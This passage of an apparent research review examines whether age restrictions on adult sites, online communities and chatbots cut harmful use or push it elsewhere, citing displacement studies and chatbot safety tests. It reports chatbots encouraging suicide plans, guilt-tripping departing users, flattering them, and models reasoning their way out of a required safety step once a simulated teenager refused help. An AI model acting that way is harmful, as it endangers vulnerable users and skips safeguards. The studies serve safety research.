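| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 | 0.64 |
| Other complying sites | 0.99 | −0.22 | 0.77 |
| Sites that didn't comply | 2.29 | +0.49 | 2.78 |
| All 25 | 4.68 | −0.49 | 4.19 |

Time on Pornhub fell by more than half, but time on the other complying sites fell by only about a fifth. These smaller sites account for more than half of the use that Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs, but that use may have other explanations. Some of the sites admitted adults who verified their age, and those adults weren't evading the restriction. The researchers think this accounts for little of the time, because Pornhub dominates the complying group and didn't offer age verification in most states. By their own figures, though, the other sites had two-fifths of the group's time.

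The researchers also decided which sites complied partly by visiting them in May 2026, well over a year after the browsing records end. Some of the sites they counted as compliant may still have been open to everyone in 2024. If so, fewer than 50 of the 100 hours were restricted, and more than a fifth of the restricted time stopped. The share would be about a third if only Pornhub had restricted access.

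Almost all the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. Comscore recorded visits to more than 200,000 other adult sites, and the researchers found no meaningful movement to obscure sites. Total time on adult sites was down by 3% in the first month and did not recover in the second, when it was down by 8%. Some of the freed time may have gone to TikTok and Reddit, which also carry adult content, but those estimates are imprecise and account for less than half of the fall.

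### What the results say about minors

Comscore doesn't collect data on minors' devices, so the 100 hours cover only adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence about teenagers. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers resemble young adults, the laws affected them less than average. But on home computers, time on adult sites fell more in households with children than in those without, perhaps because some of the visitors were children who didn't know how to bypass the block.

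Total time fell by 15% or less in every group the researchers examined, so large reductions among minors would be somewhat surprising. They are still possible because a 13-year-old, unlike an adult, may need a parent's card to buy a VPN or permission to install it.

The panel also misses visits in private browsing mode, and 87% of its devices were computers, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. These gaps probably affect the exact split between the four responses more than the broad finding that most of the use continued.

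### Why searches and browsing time give different impressions

The changes seem much larger in research based on Google searches. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each state that had a law with a blend of other states whose earlier searches had followed the same trend. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while those for XVideos rose by 48.1% and those for VPNs by 23.6%.

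Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48%, but the rise offset only about a third of the fall, because Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches. In a state with 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before the law, Pornhub would lose 153 searches and XVideos would gain 48. The preprint of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), puts the net fall at about two-thirds of the fall for Pornhub alone.

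For the sites that both studies cover, searches and browsing time agree fairly well. The combined figures below follow from the published estimates.

| | Change in searches (Lang and colleagues) | Change in time (Brown and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | −54% |
| XVideos | +48% | +33% |
| Both sites together | −26% | −19% |
| All adult sites | No estimate | −8% |

The impressions differ mainly because the browsing study also counts unrestricted sites. Half of one site's traffic is a lot for its owner but a small part of everything people watch. Similarly, a chatbot company that reported only on its own teenage users might truthfully announce that risky conversations had halved, even though total risky use by teenagers had barely changed.

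Searches are also a poor guide to VPN use. Google assigns a search to the place it seems to come from, so a Texan who connects through New York isn't counted in the Texas figures. And someone who searches for a VPN once may use it regularly for a year. *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) found that searches for "VPN" jumped by about 47% in the week of a block and faded after about 20 weeks, while searches for "free porn" stayed about 25% above normal. Ford, an economist at a think tank, considers the laws a failure and thinks VPN searches faded as people found workarounds. They would also have faded if people had tried a VPN, disliked it and given up. Browsing records could distinguish between these explanations, but Brown and colleagues followed people for only eight weeks after each block.

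In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed open and asked visitors for proof of age, using a state system that disclosed only whether they were over 18. Yet searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the average fall of 34 points across all the states studied. Many adults seem to have left rather than prove their age, even though the check was fairly private. Adults whom a chatbot company mistakes for minors may also leave, particularly if another chatbot doesn't ask for proof of age.

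### What happened when Reddit banned communities

Brown and colleagues measured time spent on sites, so their results don't show whether an hour on XVideos does more harm than an hour on Pornhub. Research on banned online communities comes closer to measuring harm, because researchers can read what people write before and after a ban.

Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of separate forums. In 2015 it banned several for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues studied whether these bans reduced hateful behaviour or moved it to other parts of the site. They found that members of the banned forums who stayed on Reddit used far less hate speech afterwards. Many had tried to carry on in new forums, but Reddit quickly banned those too, according to *Behavior Change in Response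 to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021). Reddit could do this because it controlled the new forums as well as the old ones, but a chatbot company can't shut down its competitors' services.

A larger Reddit ban in June 2020 closed about 2,000 forums. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that earlier studies had included comments in the banned forums, so measured hate speech was bound to fall when those forums closed. They counted only comments elsewhere on Reddit. The most active members of the banned forums wrote about 10% more comments there after the ban, but affected users as a whole used about 20% fewer slurs. Affected users also became less hateful than other people in the same discussions, so a move to politer topics doesn't fully explain the change.

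This is a clear case of benign displacement, since the activity moved and became less harmful. But it moved to forums where moderators and other members might object to slurs, whereas a teenager who leaves a restricted chatbot may move to one with weaker limits. The data also cover only Reddit, so they don't show what people wrote on other sites.

### When communities set up their own sites

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. One supported Donald Trump, and moved after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. The other was for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and moved after Reddit banned it. The researchers compared more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

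Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community. Both also attracted fewer newcomers, probably because people no longer came across them while browsing Reddit.

The researchers matched members who had kept the same username when they moved from Reddit to the new sites. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, but most of them posted less after moving, and the most active quarter cut their posting to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. The average member of the new sites still posted more often than the average member had on Reddit because casual members stayed behind, so the higher average doesn't show that the bans had energised people.

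In the Trump community, the share of toxic posts rose by about two-fifths among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists. The rise also appeared among members whose usernames matched before and after the move, so the angriest people moving doesn't fully explain it. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity.

The number of toxic posts can fall even if the people who move become more extreme. Suppose the Trump community had written 1,000 posts a day about its targets, of which 20 were toxic. If the number of posts fell by 55% and the toxic share rose by two-fifths, from 2% to 2.8%, it would write 450 posts a day, of which about 13 would be toxic. That is about a third fewer toxic posts, but the forum would be nastier for anyone still reading it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether this trade-off is desirable, because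 nobody knows how posts translate into harm outside the forum. Harm could rise while the number of toxic posts falls if it comes mainly from a few people whom a more hostile forum radicalises.

The study may also overstate the drop in activity because it followed each community to only one new site. When Reddit banned the incel forum, another Reddit forum reportedly became popular with the same people, and the study would not have counted their posts there.

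### Parler and the conflicting results

Researchers who looked at a wider range of destinations found much more displacement. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, and Parler went offline for more than six weeks. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used tracking data from people's computers and phones to see where Parler's users went. They counted visits to 11 fringe platforms, including visits by people who read without posting.

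The researchers compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe platforms. They estimated the percentage-point change in the chance that a person would visit on a given day.

| | Parler | Other fringe platforms |
|---|---|---|
| On computers | −7.4 | +10.9 |
| On phones | −17.6 | +15.9 |

The increases elsewhere roughly cancelled the losses on Parler, and the researchers found no significant change in total use of fringe platforms. The comparison included only 344 Parler users, so the researchers could have missed a modest net fall or rise. They also counted daily visits, not time spent, and someone who had spent an hour a day on Parler might have spent five minutes on its replacement.

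Parler's users could move easily because several similar platforms were already running, and by joining Parler they had presumably shown that they would leave a mainstream site for a fringe one. The Reddit communities had many casual members who had found them by chance. Casual members therefore seem to drop out when a mainstream service bans their community, while closing a fringe service mostly sends committed users to another one. The political crisis of early 2021 may also have kept demand for platforms like Parler unusually high.

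Studies also disagree about whether people become more extreme after they move. Many Twitter users joined Gettr, another fringe network. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (2023) reports that heavier use of Gettr wasn't associated with a substantial rise in toxicity. People who used both networks were more toxic on Twitter, where they could pick fights with political opponents. A more permissive service may bring out less abuse if the people its users want to abuse aren't on it.

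Bans on individual influencers have had more encouraging results. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that removing influencers reduced the overall attention they received online. An influencer who moves to a small platform has to persuade followers to move too, and many won't.

### How chatbots compare

Brown and colleagues suggest that the effect of online age checks may depend on how easily people can get round them and whether substitutes are available. Chatbots differ from adult websites in both respects, and the differences depend on what the teenager wants.

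Switching between adult sites takes almost no effort, because the rival site is free, needs no account and offers similar videos. Homework help is almost as easy to move, but Leah's role-play is harder because a new character won't remember her. Even on adult sites, about as much of the restricted time stopped as moved elsewhere, which suggests that many people don't switch even when a close substitute is one click away.

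However, many people didn't need to switch because a VPN kept the old site open. A VPN is much less useful against teen mode, which applies to an account wherever its owner seems to be. If VPNs hadn't worked on adult sites, some of the 30 hours that continued through them would have moved to rivals. If half of those 30 hours had moved and half had stopped, 25 of the 50 restricted hours would have stopped in total. If all 30 had moved, only 10 would have stopped. The second outcome may be closer to the truth, since people who bother to use a VPN are probably determined. A company that makes its age checks harder to fool should therefore expect some of the teenagers who used to get round them to move to a rival.

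The number of alternatives seems to matter less than whether a familiar one is still open. In the adult-site data, adults had hundreds of thousands of sites to choose from, but almost all who switched went to the two best-known rivals. If teenagers do the same, most who leave ChatGPT will try Gemini or Meta AI first. Both have limits for teenagers, so this first move may do little harm and may not get them what they want. We can't estimate from these data how many people would keep looking after a second refusal, because neither rival refused anyone.

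The share of the adult market that complies with age-check laws depends on whether one counts sites or time spent on them. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* scanned a million popular websites in August 2025 and found age checks on only 13.7% of self-described adult sites in Georgia and 14.8% in Texas. These are minimum figures, since the scan could miss some checks and might not count a site that blocked the state. But even if the true figures were twice as high, most adult sites would be ignoring the laws. Measured by time spent, about half of the market complied, because some of the largest sites did. Time is the better measure for displacement because sites with few visitors have little effect on it.

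By that measure, chatbots may look better than adult websites. The three chatbots that American teenagers use most, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, all restrict minors in some way. For homework and general questions, a large majority of teenage use is probably on services with some protection. Romantic role-play is different, because the large chatbots refuse it and companion chatbots specialise in it. If most teenagers who want role-play already use a companion app with no limits, teen mode on ChatGPT affects them as little as the Pornhub block affected people who had always used XVideos.

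The studies of banned communities probably overstate how well chatbot restrictions would work. When a banned forum moves to a new site, each member who doesn't follow makes it less interesting and gives the others a reason to quit. A companion chatbot doesn't depend on other users, so a teenager can switch to a new app without her friends, and it can hold her attention even if few people use it.

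The rise in toxicity is also only partly relevant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues link it to the loss of Reddit's moderation, and a teenager who moves to a chatbot with weaker limits loses protection in much the same way. But forum members may also provoke each other, which can't happen in a private conversation with a chatbot. The risk in Leah's conversations would depend mostly on what the new chatbot will write and how it responds when she is distressed.

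Whether a company closes an account or only restricts it may also matter. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* compared people banned from Twitter with similar people who still had accounts there. The two groups differed mainly in how active they were on Gettr and whether they stayed there, and the researchers warn that a ban leaves people wholly dependent on fringe platforms. A teenager whose account Anthropic disables is in a similar position to the banned users, although she can still choose another mainstream chatbot. With ChatGPT in teen mode, Leah might take her role-play elsewhere but keep using ChatGPT for chemistry, and she might still be using it when she needs a chatbot that tells her to talk to an adult.

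## What followed when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 could keep their accounts but would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Chat was the main reason to have an account, so these teenagers had a much stronger motive to look for another chatbot than teenagers in ChatGPT's teen mode do.

### From two hours a day to none

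Character.AI first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower that limit over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It promised ways to make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors would still be able to generate images and reread their old conversations.

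Character.AI had already tried a filtered version for teenagers. In BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the new story and game features would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot. Social media commentator Matt Navarra said in the same article that the challenge would be to make something teenagers still wanted to use, so that they didn't move to less safe services.

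To find minors, Character.AI combined its own age-prediction model with outside tools such as Persona, which OpenAI also uses (Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*). The model estimated age partly from the characters a user chose to talk to. The technology site PiunikaWeb, citing an employee's Reddit post, reported that the company would immediately move anyone the system classified as a minor to the under-18 version. A misclassified adult could return to the adult version by submitting a selfie, and then an identity document if the selfie was inconclusive. Deniz Demir, the company's head of safety engineering, said in Axios' *AI companions* (2025) that the company also tries to detect minors who open a new account with an adult's age.

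Adults whom the model misclassified as minors could not chat at all until they passed an age check. This was more restrictive than ChatGPT's teen mode, so some of the people who left Character.AI that winter were probably adults who didn't want to send a selfie.

### What teenagers used the characters for

Many of Character.AI's most enthusiastic users were teenagers who used it creatively. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied what 4,172 people wrote on the company's official Discord chat server. Half of them were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created their own characters. The researchers grouped people's reasons for using the service into regulating their emotions, experimenting creatively and working out who they were.

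Romance was also a large part of how people used Character.AI before the restriction. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts from that period. They found that many users, who were not necessarily minors, wanted long fantasy stories or romantic role-play, often with a powerful male character and the user in a weaker position. Some complained that characters introduced sex or violence they hadn't asked for, while many others complained that there was too little of either.

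The new features could replace some of these uses much better than others. A teenager who invents fantasy worlds with a character can probably continue fairly well in a story-making tool, but one who calms down by telling a character about a fight with their parents can't get the same relief from making a video. The restriction therefore took away comfort more completely than creative play, and comfort was also closely tied to the dependence that worried the company's critics.

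*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, across 260 communities, that seemed to come from teenagers. Posters described companions as a source of comfort, a place to explore their identity and a way to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described dependence, neglected schoolwork and spending time with a chatbot instead of friends. Some felt guilt or grief over a companion even though they knew it was artificial.

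We can't tell from these posts whether the typical teenager gained or lost from the restriction. The researchers searched for overreliance and gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, so harm is probably overrepresented. They used a language model to label which posts were by teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenager labels were correct, but the researchers didn't verify anyone's real age. The Discord study probably underrepresents harm, because people who join a company's official forum tend to like the product.

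### Whether sudden withdrawal is itself dangerous

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the restriction but warned that the weeks after it could be dangerous. She said in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot* that parents did not realise their children might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died. One reason for concern was the case that led to the first lawsuit, in which a boy became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment. She later interpreted this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief, but that is one parent's account, and the boy had lost his phone as well as the chatbot.

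Character.AI announced the change nearly four weeks ahead on its app, blog and user forums, reduced minors' chat time before ending it, and gave them lists of other teen forums and mental-health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought these precautions were too little. He wanted a slower reduction, active help in reaching clinicians, and guidance for parents on how to recognise dependence. Halpern asked California's public health department to warn parents. The department did not respond when KQED asked whether it would.

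The best evidence on withdrawal comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which listed 30 occasions on which a company altered or ended people's AI companions, including Character.AI's restriction. The researchers analysed the 19 that had a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit, about 7 million posts and comments in total. They used software to flag wording that suggested distress, and compared the 90 days before each change with the two weeks after. To account for general trends, they also used three unrelated forums, including one about films.

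The table gives the immediate change in the odds that a post contained each kind of language. The last two columns show how much higher the change was for some events than for others.

| Language | Average event | Extra if the change cut off part of the relationship | Extra if the company gave no practical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | +6% | +12% | No clear difference |
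| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | +46% | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear change | +35% | +49% |
| Depression | No clear change | +10% | +8% |

The average increases are small in absolute terms. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had suggested suicidal thoughts before a change, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the number to about 22. The 12% estimate is compatible with no change. Stress began to fade within the two weeks.

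The method probably exaggerates the effect on the average user. People upset about losing a companion post more in the following days, and those who don't mind have little to write about, so posts on the forum can become gloomier even if nobody's health has changed. The researchers also left out most changes that drew no complaints, which excludes many harmless ones. But some of the most distressed people may not post at all.

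Do and colleagues found no clear sign that changes affecting children or other vulnerable groups produced worse reactions. But they studied only 19 events, so they could easily have missed a difference, and their averages don't show how minors on Character.AI reacted. Their result on support is more useful to a company planning a restriction, because the company can add support. They counted measures such as exported conversations, temporary access to the old version and mental-health resources. Character.AI's lists of resources seem to qualify, though a list is weak help for a teenager who feels bereaved.

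Advance notice has a drawback if the aim is to stop teenagers from switching, because four weeks is enough time to try several other apps. When Soulmate, an earlier companion service, shut down after about a week's notice, users in a study of 58 people often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. However, an experiment that Do and colleagues cite found that people felt less loss when they knew an AI interaction was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached.

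A lost character may therefore be easier to replace than one would expect. Minors on Character.AI could still reread their old chats, so a teenager could have copied her character's description and a summary of their history into a rival app. The copy might not feel the same, but she wouldn't have to start from scratch. Keeping old chats available can soften the loss for teenagers who stop, but it can also help others continue elsewhere.

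A company can try to influence where its users go. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that when Chinese companion services closed or cut back in summer 2026, a notice from the chatbot Doubao named another service, Maoxiang, as an alternative. Character.AI pointed minors towards forums and mental-health resources, which are safer but don't offer what the teenagers had lost.

### Small developers who recruited departing users

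Other companies quickly offered a closer substitute. For the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Effie Webb interviewed four people who had built small chatbot platforms. After Character.AI announced its restriction, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and developers replied with links to their own sites.

"People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," said Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026. He put the age of his core users at "16 to 25, give or take". Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it from Paris, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he can promote it and also advertises on Discord.

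Minh Luong, the London-based developer of OpenCharacter, said users arrived "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities. He gained his first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. He has since sold the platform. He said it now has 100,000 users and that the average user spent about half an hour a day on it. Campo claimed nearly 400 users.

These accounts are good evidence that people moved from Character.AI to smaller services, because two developers describe it independently and one of them planned his business around it. They are weaker evidence that those people were minors who had lost access. Luong said his users were "on the younger side" but collected no data on age. The Bureau's article doesn't say when his first 10,000 users arrived, so some may have come before the restriction. Character.AI had also been losing users over its content filters.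 *Technically Love* (2026), a study of how Reddit users discuss romance with AI, draws on a forum called CharacterAIrunaways, whose members aren't necessarily minors.

A teenager who did move could well have ended up on a worse service, which would be malign displacement. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found that many only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. Some offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm. OpenCharacter let users connect models that other people had stripped of their safety training, and Luong said most of the conversations he saw were romantic or sexual.

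Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them. He had also set up automatic emails to bring back users who hadn't written for several days, which would include teenagers who were about to quit. The emails had lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

But Character.AI wasn't safe to begin with, so the difference in risk may be smaller than these examples suggest. Kieserman and colleagues reported a Character.AI character that its creator had described as a paedophile, and it was still available several months later. The Bureau also cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School on 1,200 goodbyes across the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37% of cases, the chatbot used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when the user tried to leave. Teenagers who switched from Character.AI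 to a small site had probably met that tactic before, but they had left a company large enough for parents to sue and regulators to question.

Small developers also have a financial reason not to check ages. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, said stronger verification would only drive users away, but he had raised his app's stated minimum age from 13 to 16. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues report in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s* that on 15 June 2026, eight days after the Bureau's article, the British government announced a plan to restrict romantic companion chatbots to adults. The rule would apply to both HereHaven and Character.AI, although a developer abroad might ignore it.

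### How many teenagers switched

The developers' numbers are too small to account for most of the teenagers affected. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 9% of American teenagers, or nearly two million, used Character.AI. Even if all of OpenCharacter's 100,000 users were American teenagers who had left Character.AI, they would be only about one in twenty of that group. If a large share of minors switched, most must have gone to other services, perhaps the bigger companion apps. That would fit the evidence from adult websites, where people who switched mostly chose well-known rivals.

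The Bureau reports that people in the UK make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to AI companion sites. The figure comes from *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), which used data from January to March 2025. Character.AI announced its restriction almost seven months after that period ended, so these visits can't be a result of it.

Most of the 46 to 91 million visits are to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Qian and colleagues included an estimated share of visits to these chatbots because some people use them for companionship. They also report that romantic and sexual companion sites received 5.2 million UK visits a month, or 44% of the market. That percentage is consistent with the total only if the market excludes general-purpose chatbots, which puts the market at about 12 million visits. The remaining visits, at least 34 million, would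 therefore be estimated companionship use of ChatGPT and similar services.

A newer total wouldn't show switching either. If UK companion sites had 12 million visits a month and a million of those moved from Character.AI to its competitors, the total would still be 12 million. If it rose to 15 million, the cause might be ordinary growth, since UK visits to multipurpose companion sites were already growing by about 25% a month in early 2025. The data also count visits rather than people, mostly miss mobile apps, and don't separate 15-year-olds from adults.

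Surveys of children avoid that last problem, but a single survey can't show a change. The eSafety Commissioner's *Talking to machines* reports that 8% of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion and 78% had used an AI assistant. The survey ran in February and March 2026, a few months after the restriction. The 8% would include both a child who had used Character.AI once in 2024 and a child who had just moved to HereHaven.

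Some users left Character.AI for services with weaker protections, but none of this evidence shows what share of restricted minors did. It could be one in twenty or more than half. To narrow that range, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers across services from before a restriction until well after it. Character.AI announced its restriction nearly four weeks in advance, which would have been enough time to survey a group of its teenage users before it took effect.

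## Safeguards built into the model for every user

A chatbot company doesn't have to identify minors if it gives everyone the same protection. If its chatbot responds well to any user who mentions suicide, it will respond well to Leah even if her account gives her age as 30. In *Children Are Not the Enemy*, Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues (2026) defend this approach for technology in general, arguing that developers should design any system children are likely to use with children in mind, instead of designing it for adults and then trying to keep children out. They accept that some services should stay closed to children.

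### How a model-level safeguard works

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to deal better with psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote guides to good and bad replies, asked mental-health experts to review them, trained the model to follow them and tested the result. If a user writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people, the model should now answer kindly but encourage them to spend time with others.

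On a set of difficult conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance and from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide. OpenAI set the standard itself. It also chose conversations that its models tended to handle badly, so these aren't the rates in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the improvement.

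A company can also add classifiers that check the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both. The companion app Chai, for example, switches to a specially trained model when it flags a message as inappropriate, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. These checks don't need a large model. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes a small model trained to reproduce a much larger one's child-safety ratings. Its ratings matched the larger model's about 80% of the time and were at most one step off 96% of the time.

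Crises are rare, so even a good classifier raises many false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in every million. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise 1,350 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones for every million users. If each flag sent an alert to a parent, about seven in eight alerts would be mistaken. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only asks how the user is feeling and mentions a hotline.

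Some risks become clear only over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about warning signs that the model can consult later. In tests spread over several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so we can't tell how often the model still fails.

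### What adults need too, and what they may want

An adult in a crisis needs a good response as much as a teenager does, so there is little reason to limit that protection to minors. It also seems to have little downside for other users. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the safety summaries.

Sexual fiction and frank discussion of risk are different because many adults want them and may legitimately have them. For example, an adult who is going to take a drug anyway may be safer if the chatbot explains which combinations are dangerous, while a company might reasonably give a 14-year-old a more guarded answer. Age limits make sense only where the right reply depends on the user's age.

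Australia's rules for companion chatbots make the same distinction. According to eSafety, companies can either stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for anyone or check users' ages, but they must provide crisis and mental-health information either way.

It is harder to decide whether safeguards against emotional dependence should apply to every user. A lonely adult might want a devoted companion and resent one that keeps suggesting they call a friend. ITIF cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models, which flatter and agree with them, even when the models gave bad advice. This suggests that adults would notice if the flattery were removed, though it doesn't show that flattery is good for them. OpenAI discourages emotional reliance in all users, and its teen mode adds stricter limits on romantic role-play.

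### Ways round that stop working

If a limit applies to everyone, Leah can't avoid it by giving a false birth year, opening a second account, using her brother's login or signing out. The company's mistakes about users' ages also don't affect who gets the limit, so no adult has to send a selfie to correct one.

Model-level safeguards can also protect minors where account settings don't. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that 75% of American teenagers and tweens use the AI answers in search results. Parents can turn off Google's Gemini chatbot but not those answers, so only changing the answers would protect children who see them.

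Safety summaries are a partial exception because they depend on what the user wrote before. If a girl signs out or opens a new account, the chatbot would presumably no longer have access to them. It should still respond well to what she writes next, but it couldn't take earlier warning signs into account.

### What models do differently for a teenager

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, shows which protections depend on knowing the user's age. The researchers ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 models. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers ran the scenarios once with no added instructions and once with a prompt that said the user was 13 to 17 and told the model how to keep teenagers safe. A second AI model scored the replies against 22 criteria.

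| Type of failure | No added prompt | Teen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual limits | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The teen prompt helped a great deal with romance and dependence but hardly at all with recognising and responding to danger. Better age prediction wouldn't fix the most serious failures, since the models made them even when the prompt identified the user as a teenager. Fixing them requires a better model, which would help adults as well.

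Besides giving an age, the prompt told the model to avoid emotional dependence and to encourage support from trusted people. A company could give those two instructions for every user. But age alone seems to matter too. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that safety scores rose by an average of 26 points when testers told the models they were talking to a child of a specific age.

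The choice of model made an even bigger difference in the SAFE-Teen test. Without the teen prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol did better without the prompt than Gemini 3.6 Flash did with it (43.6%). A teenager who passes as an adult on one service could therefore be safer than one in teen mode on another. However, the researchers tested the models directly, and the companies' apps may add protections.

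When the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit, failures rose by about 12 percentage points for both substance misuse and mental-health diagnosis. With the teen prompt, they still rose by 4 points for substance misuse and 10 for mental-health diagnosis. A limit that Leah can't avoid by opening a new account may therefore still fail if she keeps asking.

These failure rates are higher than the chance of a bad reply in any one conversation because Mock and colleagues tested several versions of each scenario and counted a failure if the model failed in any of them. In the conversations where the teenager accepted or declined outside help, the rates were 20% to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it. No real teenagers took part, and the AI judge agreed only moderately with clinicians about how good a reply was.

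The scoring may favour replies that make teenagers leave the conversation, as it may in Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens. Some models wrote out reasoning before replying, and occasionally this reasoning identified a risk but gave grounds for skipping or delaying a required step, almost always that the teenager had already refused help. The judge failed 68% of those replies, though repeating the advice might have ended the conversation.

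### General assistants and companion apps

Companion apps have done much worse than general assistants in tests of how they respond to crises. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots on cases of teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Paediatricians who didn't know which chatbot had written each reply judged 83% of the general assistants' replies appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'.

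In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the apps' public versions, with 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated users included a teenage boy and girl, and each user either had suicidal thoughts or had also made a suicide plan. An AI judge counted harmful behaviours, such as endorsing the user's hopelessness or encouraging the plan.

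| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0–92.5% |

Companion apps referred users to crisis help 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Grok is a general assistant but did about as badly as the companions, so a teenager who switches from ChatGPT to another well-known chatbot isn't necessarily safe. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, which shows a model can recognise the danger and still respond harmfully. Of the three Character.AI characters, the one presented as a therapist did worst.

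The simulated users came from Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, which may have confused some models. The results also combine teenagers with adults, but when Liao and colleagues looked only at simulated teenagers with suicidal thoughts and no plan, companion apps still averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation and general assistants averaged 4.2. Character.AI has closed open-ended chat to minors, so a teenager would now have to pass as an adult to use it.

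Short tests can make a chatbot look safer than it is. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play characters. Only 16% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe did so in the first reply. Tests of openly harmful requests can also mislead. *CAREBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 reliably refused such requests on another benchmark but often missed early signs of danger to a child.

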